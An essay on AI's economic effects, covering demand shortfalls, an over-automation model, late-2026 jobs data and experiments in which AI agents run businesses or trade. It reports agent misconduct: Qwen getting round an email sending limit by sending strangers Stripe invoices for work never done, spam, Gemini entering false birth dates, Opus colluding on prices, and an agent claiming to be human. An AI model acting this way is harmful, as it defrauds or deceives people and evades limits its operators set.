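Flight also argues that businesses won't adopt AI as fast as the technology improves. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. In early 2026, surveys found that daily use of AI at work was fairly steady, and employers were advertising 11% more software engineering jobs than a year earlier. These figures are less reassuring about the rest of the year, because scores on Mazeika and colleagues' test of freelance work had risen steeply by November, and employers may take a while to react to a change that large.

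The cost of computing power is another limit. If companies tried to replace office workers all at once, they could bid up the price of chips and electricity until some people were cheaper than AI. But this might not help workers much at the memo's prices. The AI that replaces the product manager costs $200 a month and her salary was $15,000, so its price would have to rise more than 75-fold before she was cheaper.

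Real bills can be much higher than $200. Citadel Securities' *The Economics of Intelligence*, a later note, reports that Uber's chief technology officer had apparently used up an AI budget by mid-April, which would mean spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. Companies that keep overspending might slow down. But a company could also go over budget because its staff find AI so useful, so overspending doesn't show that people are cheaper than AI.

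### Who gets the money

Flight's most important objection is that, as a matter of accounting, an economy can't produce more and more while total demand collapses. When output rises, somebody must be buying it, so consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports must have risen too.

This is correct, and it rules out Ghost GDP in the literal sense. When a company pays for AI, its payment becomes income for the AI supplier's staff and shareholders, and for the chipmaker and the power company. The effect on households depends on who receives this income and what they do with it.

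Suppose $100 of income moves from workers, who would have spent $90 of it, to owners, who spend $30. Household spending falls by $60, which the owners save. Somebody has to spend that $60, or companies will be left with goods they can't sell. In the table, the $10 that workers would have saved is assumed to have paid for new machines.

| | Before | Nothing fills the gap | Machines fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
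| Workers' purchases | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| Owners' purchases | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| New machines | $10 | $10 | $70 |
| **Total demand** | **$100** | **$40** | **$100** |

In the middle column, companies sell less, so they produce less and GDP falls. In the last column, GDP is the same as before, but households get a third of what they used to.

Flight's objection overlooks that the memo moves from one situation to the other. GDP grows strongly through 2026 while companies invest heavily in AI, and by the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession. Both stages are consistent with the rules of accounting, but the memo's claim during the recession that "The output is still there" is wrong.

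The government could fill the gap by borrowing $60 and spending it on roads. Taxing the owners and giving the money to the workers would take more money, because the owners would cut their spending by 30 cents for each dollar of tax. The government would have to move all $100 back to the workers to restore the $60 of lost spending. Foreign customers could also buy the unsold goods, though that is harder if their economies have the same problem.

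If nothing fills the gap, a spiral is possible but not inevitable. Suppose companies lose $60 of sales and respond by cutting another $70 of wages. Workers then spend $63 less, while owners are $10 better off and spend $3 more, so sales fall by another $60. If companies cut wages by more than $70 for every $60 of lost sales, each round is worse than the one before. If they cut by less, the losses shrink and the slump eventually levels off. The memo's spiral depends on companies continuing to cut pay by more than they lose in sales, and the memo doesn't explain why they would all be able to do that.

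Flight errs in the other direction by arguing that a lasting slump would require AI to replace nearly all workers, with almost no response from governments or investors. The $60 gap appears as soon as the first $100 moves, and ordinary recessions happen without anything close to full automation. He is more convincing when he expects governments to act before most voters lose their jobs.

### Why companies might not hold back

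*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might continue layoffs even if they can see that they will lose customers as a result. A company that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose 20 equal companies share a market. Each can replace a worker who earns $100 with AI that costs $60, saving $40. If one does, the worker's $100 goes to the owners of the company and its AI supplier, and household spending falls by $60, as before. The 20 companies share that loss equally, so the one that automated loses only $3 in sales. The table shows how much one company gains or loses in total, depending on what the others do.

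| | The other 19 keep their workers | The other 19 automate |
|---|---|---|
| **It keeps its worker** | $0 | −$57 |
| **It automates** | +$37 | −$20 |

Whatever the others do, each company is $37 better off if it automates. So they all automate, and each ends up $20 worse off than if none had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Understanding the problem doesn't help, because each company would make the same choice even if it could predict exactly what the others would do.

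In the full model, some jobs are harder to automate than others, so companies automate only part of their work. With *N* companies, each one automates this fraction of its jobs:

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

Here *s* is the saving per job, ℓ is the total spending lost per job, and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. If the companies chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would use ℓ instead of ℓ/*N* and automate less. In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30% of their lost wages elsewhere. With very many competitors, companies automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profit.

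More competition makes the problem worse because each company bears a smaller share of the lost spending. A monopolist would bear all of it and automate the right amount if workers spent money only in their own industry. But a carmaker with no competitors would still ignore most of the damage, because its former staff would mainly cut back on things other than cars.

Better AI doesn't solve the problem either. If it lets a company produce more, the company has another reason to automate, because it can take customers from its rivals. But when all the companies automate, none of them gains any customers.

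### Which assumptions matter

The basic version of the model assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry and that no other spending rises to replace the lost demand. In an extension, owners spend some of their profits. If they spent 30%, 20 companies would behave as though there were only about 14, so they would automate less but still too much. The $3 in the example counts only the first round of spending, while in the extension owners also cut back when their profits fall. If investment or government spending replaced all the lost demand, there would be no lost sales for companies to ignore.

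Companies in the basic model always produce the same amount, so when people have less to spend, the price falls until everything sells. Buyers get as many goods as before for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that workers and owners both lose, but they measure the losses in dollars of income. Someone who kept their job could buy more, as Flight expects, but people who lost their jobs could still be much worse off.

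### The six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies, judging each by whether it stops companies from automating too much. A universal basic income doesn't, because it raises a company's sales by the same amount whether or not the company automates. A tax on profits doesn't either, because the company keeps part of the gain from automating. At a rate of 20%, the $37 gain falls to $29.60. Both policies could still do a lot for people without jobs, so this is a narrow reason to reject them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend basic income as a complement to other measures.

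Retraining helps more. If the displaced workers found new jobs at half their old pay, they would spend $45 instead of nothing, and the total loss would drop from $60 to $15. Automation would then be profitable for the companies as a group, though each would still ignore most of the remaining loss. If the new jobs paid better than the old ones, companies would automate too little, because their rivals would get most of the extra sales.

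Giving workers a share of profits also helps, since they would spend more of the money than other owners. But companies wouldn't do this voluntarily, because a company that gave its workers $1 would get back less than 5 cents in sales, even if the workers spent 90 cents of it in the industry.

The companies could also agree to stop automating, as the directors in Critch's story might want to. In the example, a group of 13 companies would bear $39 of the loss from each automated job but save $40, so they would still automate. At least 14 companies would have to join before the group gained from stopping, and each member could then gain $37 for every job it secretly automated.

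The only complete remedy in the model is a tax on automation itself, set at $57 per job, the part of the loss that falls on other companies. A company that saves $40 by automating a job would no longer do it, but one that saves $90 would still come out $30 ahead. The government could spend the revenue on retraining and lower the tax as more people found work. But it would have to measure how many jobs each company had automated, and companies might move the work to a country without the tax.

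### The American economy in late 2026

The memo's first year is nearly over, and unemployment has fallen. It was 4.28% when Citadel Securities published its reply, and 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Hiring has stalled, as that title suggests, but unemployment remains far below the memo's 10.2%.

Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from companies not hiring, which attracts much less attention than layoffs. AI may be one cause, but the decline began before AI agents could do much office work.

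By the memo's estimate, a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%. If about 80 million Americans have white-collar jobs, losing 700,000 of those jobs is a fall of roughly 0.9%, which would cut spending on non-essentials by less than 2%. A drop in spending that size would be easy to miss if it were spread over more than three years, especially if people in other jobs were spending more.

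Some large layoffs fit the story. Four days after the memo, the payments company Block announced that it was cutting nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive said that AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary. But Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies blamed AI for a total of 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, while building data centres has created 319,000 more construction jobs than the earlier trend would predict. These are different kinds of estimates, and a laid-off accountant can't easily become an electrician, but so far the AI boom may have supported about as many jobs as it has visibly destroyed.

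Workers' share of income has been falling for decades, from 64% of GDP in 1974 to 56% in 2024 by the memo's figures. In the memo's scenario, it then falls another ten points in four years, more than 15 times the earlier rate. The Bank of America Institute reported in February that recent productivity gains had mostly gone to profits.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this to the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks Britain and America have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. A similar pause seems a more likely result of AI than the crash the memo describes, at least in the next few years.

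### What could replace the shoppers

Spending on AI infrastructure was about $650 billion a year in early 2026, or 2% of American GDP. Only part of this adds to American output. If a company spends $60 on a data centre and $35 of that goes on imported chips, demand for American goods rises by only $25. If total spending stayed at $650 billion next year, it would help to maintain GDP but add nothing to its growth.

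In the memo, the largest data-centre companies spend $150 to $200 billion a quarter, or $600 to $800 billion a year, which is close to the real figure for 2026. But workers' share of GDP in the scenario has fallen by ten points, which is worth $3.2 trillion a year in an economy of about $32 trillion. If workers would have spent 90% of that income and owners spend 30%, demand is about $1.9 trillion a year lower. AI investment would have to quadruple to replace that demand, and in the scenario it hardly grows.

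The real gap would probably be smaller, and so easier for investment to fill. Well-paid office workers save more than 10% of their income. The memo also attributes over half of American consumer spending to the top 10% of earners, many of whom own shares and would receive some of the extra profits.

If investment did fill the gap, the slump would end, or never start. Factories and building sites would be busy again, but with data centres and power stations instead of family cars and restaurants. Kalecki asked why anyone would keep investing that much. For a while, companies would buy AI to save on wages, even if their sales were falling. Once they had no wages left to cut, new data centres would be profitable only if they found other customers. If most households were short of money, those customers would increasingly be other automated companies.

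## AI agents given real businesses to run

AI agents already run a few real companies, and so far the ones that make sales sell to people. Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that hands businesses to AI models and publishes the results. *Andon Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, lists ten staff and gives the company's aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Andon Labs wants to know when AI will be able to acquire resources on its own, which could be dangerous if the AI used the money for its own ends. The company also benefits from publicity, because it has begun opening its platform, Pion, to people who want AI to run their companies.

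### The vending machine at Anthropic

Andon Labs started with a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) describes how an early model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, decided someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI. Models have improved a lot since then. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which scores agents on the money they have at the end of the simulated year, GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,500.

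The first real machine went into Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's published instructions told the agent that it owned the machine, its task was "to generate profits" by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs staff restocked the machine for an hourly fee.

The agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, lost money. According to Anthropic, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

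This partly benefited the customers. Suppose the machine pays $100 for a cube and sells it for $60 to someone who would have paid $80. The customer gains $20 and the machine loses $40, so the sale wastes $20 overall, but the machine's accounts show only the $40 loss.

Technews reports that by the end of 2025, the best models could run vending machines at a profit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. But profit also depended on the customers. In December 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the AI running another Andon Labs machine to give away its entire stock.

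### Luna's shop

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company signed a three-year lease and let an agent called Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna, which runs on Claude, had $100,000 and a company credit card. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired three people. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles stock, prices and suppliers, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

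By September, only $60,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. The reporter had to buy a soda from Luna over a telephone, although there was a clerk at the counter. The shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, even before rent and wages. At that rate, the remaining money would last about eight months, but the lease has two and a half years left.

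It's unclear how much of the shop Luna manages. Luna says in *On Running a Real Business* that nobody approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards in advance. But the SFGate reporter says people still have to rubber-stamp its decisions, and a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He doesn't always go when Luna sends him to the back room, since he would rather stay on the shop floor. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. An employee interviewed by Pirate Wires called the job the easiest he has ever had.

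Luna's decisions can still matter a great deal to the staff. In August it fired an employee for arriving late, leaving their post and charging snacks to the shop's credit card. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reported the dismissal and complained that the shop had no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. Petersson told Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that he wants the shop to make people think about what AI will do to jobs. Either way, the shop could be worth $40,000 to its owners without selling much, and that value would never appear in its accounts.

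Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) adds in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Neither the café nor the shop had made a profit by September.

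### Seven agents told to make money

Luna had a shop to run, but Bottleneck Labs, another company that experiments with AI-run businesses, assigned its seven agents no particular business. According to its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent got $300, a computer, an email address and payment accounts, and had 72 hours to follow the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

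Together, the agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 set up a CV-rewriting service and collected the addresses of people who had posted in an online forum that they were looking for work. One of these people complained publicly of getting about three emails a day.

Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's software for problems. When its email providers limited how much it could send, it got around the limit by sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails each one to the recipient. It billed strangers a total of $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive, then concluded that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action". Grok billed another $81 in the same way. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

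Alexander had predicted that automated companies would look for loopholes in rules, and two agents found the same one within three days. The limit covered only email, so they switched to another way of bothering people.

Qwen sent 50 invoices averaging $247. If just two recipients had paid that amount by mistake, Qwen would have finished in profit even if it had spent all of its starting $300. It would probably also have ranked first by profit, since none of the other agents earned anything.

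The emails also wasted their recipients' time. If each one took half a minute, together they took about 23 hours. At $30 an hour, that is roughly $700, almost twice the $360 that the agents spent from their bank accounts. The agents' balances include neither these externalities nor the $2,800 that Bottleneck Labs paid to run the models.

Grok also paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs did not count as revenue. The experiment had no other sales.

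The wording of the instruction probably affected how the agents behaved, since it mentioned money and urgency but not customers, honesty or the law. Yet the agents responded very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages offering to improve people's websites, got no replies and tried something else. Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours. Each model was run only once, so nobody can say how much of the difference came from the models and how much from chance.

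### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs set stricter rules for its own test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026. Three leading models each invented and ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents couldn't contact strangers to make sales, and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

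All 15 businesses lost money.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Total loss | $447 | $1,013 | $1,282 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest loss | $18 | $95 | $130 |
| Largest loss | $254 | $503 | $311 |

The ranking was by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away willing customers. Andon Labs said that Astra had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". But Astra still lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have ranked above it.

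Claude made nearly all the sales. Its best-selling products were energy reports that builders need for permits ($316) and funeral programmes printed or designed the same day ($338). The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses but also the largest loss, because it spent about $840.

Claude might have come close to breaking even if it had turned as large a share of visitors into customers as a typical business run by people does. All its sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with a typical rate of about 4%. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, against costs of about $1,710. If serving the extra customers had cost nothing, Claude would have lost about $14 per business, which would have put it ahead of Astra.

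The rules against contacting strangers seem to have helped, since customers came by clicking on an advert. But the models were newer than Bottleneck Labs' and may have behaved better even without the rules. Their behaviour also varied. Gemini twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude refused to enter a false birth date. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it made 21 requests for human help in a test meant to run without any.

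A new business run by a person would rarely be in profit after 77 hours either. That is too short a time to win repeat customers or get recommendations, and five businesses per model in the run-up to Christmas is a very small sample. The results show that these agents could set up a business and find a few buyers, but not whether they could keep one going for a year. The losses also exclude the cost of running the models, which could have been more than everything the businesses spent.

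### What the businesses needed from people

The San Francisco company Skyfall AI avoids having to find first customers by buying businesses that already have them. In July 2026, it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software company, put AI in charge and try to double its revenue within six months. People would sign the purchase documents, set up the AI systems, open bank accounts and file tax and regulatory paperwork. Any staff would get a "generous departure package", much like the workers in Critch's story.

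*Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses by November. A network of agents called Steve runs them. Monthly revenue has risen 127.7% at one business and is still 3% below its level at purchase at another, while the third is too new to judge. These are Skyfall's own figures, and they measure revenue, which can rise while a company loses money, as it did at Claude's funeral business.

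People also have a larger role than the July plan suggested, because a human owner now sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Steve did solve one management problem itself. Two agents kept passing a website update back and forth because neither would take responsibility and one lacked the access to make it. Steve changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent steps in when others disagree.

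All these businesses depended on people or on companies that people own.

| | Company behind it | Money and accounts | Physical work | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | Andon Labs, with Anthropic | Starting balance | Andon Labs staff | Anthropic employees |
| Luna's shop | Andon Labs | $100,000 and a credit card | Shop clerks | Passers-by |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | Bottleneck Labs | $300 each, bank and payment accounts | None | None |
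| Andon Labs' 15 businesses | Andon Labs | $1,000 each, bank and payment accounts | No human help allowed | Buyers who clicked on adverts |
| Skyfall's three businesses | Skyfall AI | Accounts opened by people | None, because they are digital | Existing and new customers |

AI-run businesses may need less physical work from people as robots improve, and online businesses may need hardly any. But improving the model won't give it legal ownership. Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and Luna its "Owner", but Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the staff. Any profit Luna makes will belong to Andon Labs.

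### A company without owners

Company law generally assumes that people are in charge somewhere. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be human. Britain requires at least one human director. Directors can take advice from software and let it make everyday decisions, but they remain responsible for overseeing the company. Shareholders can be other companies, as in Alexander's chains of ownership.

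An American limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Its owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement, and it doesn't need a board. In 2014, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this could let software control a company with no human owner. Someone would set up an LLC as its only member, write an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a certain program decides, put in some money and then resign. The LLC would then have no members but could still own property and sign contracts.

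Under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. If a state required at least one member, two LLCs could each own the other. Alexander's mine and robot maker, which trade only with each other, could then also own each other, leaving no human shareholders to demand a payout.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed in 2018 that such companies were possible and thought criminals would find them especially useful, since there would be nobody to send to prison. LoPucki also doubted that states would stop such companies, because they compete for company registrations and the fees these bring.

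The lawyer Matthew Scherer and other critics doubt that courts would accept Bayern's reading. Lawmakers wrote these rules for ordinary situations, such as giving heirs time to take over after a sole owner dies, and a court could refuse to apply them to something so different. An operating agreement is also an agreement among members, so it is unclear what keeps it in force when there are none. No court appears to have settled the question, and a legislature could prevent this arrangement by requiring every LLC to have a human owner, directly or through other entities.

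Even if the law allowed it, an ownerless company would have practical problems. American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. A founder could open the account before resigning, but the bank might close it if it learned that nobody was left in the company. The company would also have to cover its own costs, because no owner would put in more money. If it lost money as fast as Astra's average business, its first $1,000 would last about five weeks.

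## Machines that already trade with machines

The AI agents that Andon Labs and Skyfall put in charge of businesses needed people to buy from them. Simpler programs have set prices, placed orders and paid each other since long before those agents existed. Most of this trade is routine, such as a warehouse's software ordering printer paper from a supplier's software. Three cases became famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how often that happens.

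### A $23 million book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went on Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies starting at $35.54 and two new ones starting at $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains what was going on. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Over a full day, each price was therefore multiplied by

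0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

This is a rise of nearly 27% a day, and because the product is above 1, the rise has no limit. If bordeebook had added less than 0.17%, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen towards zero. At 27% a day, a $135 book reaches $23.7 million in about 51 days.

Each pricing rule makes some sense on its own. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and charged more because it planned to buy profnath's if an order came in. At the peak, buying that copy would have cost bordeebook about $18.7 million.

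The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. Eisen mentions no sale, so the $23.7 million was only an asking price and added nothing to anyone's revenue or to GDP. Alexander cited the book as a hint that a self-sustaining economy might arise by accident, but it is a weak precedent. A seller can post a higher price without using more resources, whereas Alexander's mine and robot maker would need more steel every time they grew.

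### Songs that nobody heard

Real money changed hands in the case of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina who collected royalties without needing an audience. The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), alleges that Smith opened thousands of accounts on services such as Spotify and Apple Music under false names. Software then made these accounts play songs he owned, all day long. In October 2017 he emailed himself the sums. He had 1,040 accounts, each could play about 636 songs a day, and he expected half a cent per play:

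1,040 × 636 × $0.005 ≈ $3,307 a day

That is about $1.2 million a year. Each account would earn roughly $95 a month, far more than a subscription costs.

Streaming services look for songs with suspiciously high play counts, so Smith needed a huge number of songs to spread the plays across. From 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied thousands of them for a share of the income. Smith gave them random titles, like "Zygotic Washstands", and credited them to invented artists, like "Calorie Screams". In 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays.

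The bots also looked like paying customers. Smith bought them family plans, which are cheaper per person, and told a helper to make sure everyone in the made-up families was over 18. Between about 2020 and 2023 he spent $1.3 million of his royalties on their subscriptions, so some of the money the services paid him went back to them.

The rest came from people. Streaming services generally pay out a fixed percentage of their revenue and divide it according to plays, so every play by a bot reduces what a play by a person earns. In this illustrative example, the service pays out 70%.

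| | No bots | Bots make a third of plays | Only bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's subscriptions | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Bots' subscriptions | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Real musicians receive | $700 | $490 | $0 |
| The bots' owner receives | $0 | $245 | $35 |
| The owner's profit | $0 | $195 | −$15 |

In the middle column, the real musicians lose $210, of which the bots' owner gets $195 and the service keeps $15. In the last column, the owner gets back only 70 cents of each dollar spent on the bots' subscriptions. If the owner kept putting that money back into subscriptions, less than 3 cents of the original dollar would be left after ten rounds. The scheme could survive only on money from human listeners, even though it looked like machines doing business with machines.

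The indictment alleged that Smith took in more than $10 million. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) calls the technology "super intelligence", which is an overstatement for bots that played songs.

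Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors and music industry groups disputed this. The way services divide the money supports the prosecutors, but it also spreads the loss widely enough that the lawyers could try the argument. If a million musicians had shared an $8 million loss equally, each would have lost $8 over seven years without noticing.

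A music distributor warned Smith in March 2018 that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of abuse, and in October it said it would withdraw all his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in March 2019. He denied everything and, according to the indictment, carried on until 2024.

### Passing contracts around in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size had taken the same fund more than five hours. This account comes from the official report by staff of two US market regulators, and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

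Many of the early buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another, and the fund's program counted these trades as volume. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If half of that volume was the same contracts going back and forth, 4,500 of the 9,000 would be a response only to the traders' reselling.

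In the worst 14 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. At the fund's valuation, that was about $1.5 billion of trading for $11 million of net purchases. The report calls this a "hot potato" effect. The price fell 1.7% in those seconds, and the volume of waiting buy orders dropped to less than 1% of its level that morning. Trading volume was therefore a misleading measure of how much demand there was from buyers.

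At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and prices then began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for longer because many firms' programs had switched themselves off, leaving hardly any buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most share prices were back to normal by 3 p.m.

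That evening, the exchanges and an industry regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% away from the share's 2:40 price. Many of the 20,000 cancelled trades came from small investors. Someone whose automatic order had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $20 did not. Those who lost money were mostly savers or funds managing their savings, and whoever had bought from them gained.

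Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues examined the exchange's detailed records to find out who was responsible. Their presentation, *The Flash Crash*, concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days. This is not very reassuring, since it means programs doing what they did every day could make a bad situation much worse.

### Agents on both sides of the deal

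The programs in these cases followed fixed rules or narrow strategies. Language models can negotiate over almost anything, and researchers have begun to use them as both buyers and sellers in markets.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. They search for each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The customers and businesses are invented, so the researchers know what each customer wants and can calculate the best result the agents could have achieved for them. The best models came close to that result when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse in larger markets. All of them tended to take the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. In Grey and Segerie's version of the production web, a steelmaker drops its human suppliers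 because waiting for them costs money, but an agent that takes the first offer would drop them even without that cost.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for the company's employees, who then met to exchange the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents bargained on the messaging service Slack without human help. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings. The participants liked it, and some said they would pay for such a service.

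ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* explains that Anthropic had secretly set up four versions of the market, only one of which decided the real exchanges. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Opus or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that, among the 69 employees, Opus made about two more deals per person than Haiku, got $2.68 more for each item it sold, and paid $2.45 less for each item it bought.

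These are small amounts, but the average deal was only about $22, so the better model was worth more than 10% of the price. At the same percentage, the difference on a $10,000 used car would be over $1,000. The people with Haiku didn't clearly notice that they were doing worse. A family can check that its shopping agent bought the right groceries, but it never sees the deal a better agent would have made. If the best agents cost more, richer people could get lower prices on everything agents haggle over, and poorer people might still be satisfied with their own agents.

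The agents in Project Deal had no long-term interests to protect, unlike those in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Andon Labs' year-long vending-machine simulation. Several agents compete in it, and they can email and trade with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 used the emails to persuade its rivals to fix prices. The customers were simulated, so nobody overpaid, but people who fixed prices in a real market could go to prison. The emails leave evidence of collusion, whereas the pricing algorithms that Hadfield and Koh describe learned to keep prices high without sending each other any messages.

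Hadfield and Koh point out that people could design their agents to be stubborn. A negotiator who isn't desperate for a deal usually gets a better one, and it is much easier to give software that attitude than to find a person who has it. If a snowboard is worth $60 to its owner and $100 to a buyer, a sale creates $40 of benefit. But if each agent refuses any deal that gives its side less than $30 of that benefit, no sale happens and the $40 is lost. Each person may still have been right to choose a stubborn agent, given what the other might choose.

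### Names, records and courts

Markets depend on institutions that people built for people. Hadfield and Koh give the example of surnames, which the Qin dynasty imposed on its subjects in the fourth century BCE, partly to tax them. Today people need registered identities to use the courts, and lenders need to know whose debts they are looking at. The table gives some possible equivalents for AI agents and a problem with each.

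| | For people and companies | For AI agents | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Birth records and company registers | A register that links each agent to a person or company | Owners can copy an agent or replace it in seconds |
| **Liability** | People pay for harm they could have foreseen | New rules for owners, or agents with assets of their own | Nobody may have foreseen what the agent would do |
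| **Reputation** | Credit ratings and past customers | Lasting records of each agent's behaviour | Agents might erase, fake or sell their records |
| **Enforcement** | Courts, fines and professional licences | Digital courts, licensed agents and approved trading platforms | Regulators have to understand the agents |

Liability is difficult because owners increasingly give agents very general instructions. If an owner tells an agent to make $1 million and it defrauds a stranger, the owner can say they never authorised fraud and couldn't have predicted it. Existing law often accepts such arguments. A rule that owners always pay would protect the stranger, but it might also stop people from using mostly harmless agents.

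Keeping more records isn't always better. A permanent blacklist would give agents a strong reason to honor their contracts, but it would also punish those that broke one by accident. Long records can also lead everyone to trade with the same few established agents, which leaves newcomers no chance to prove themselves. In one model that Hadfield and Koh cite, if agents can falsify their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived agents, though it can sometimes survive among shorter-lived ones.

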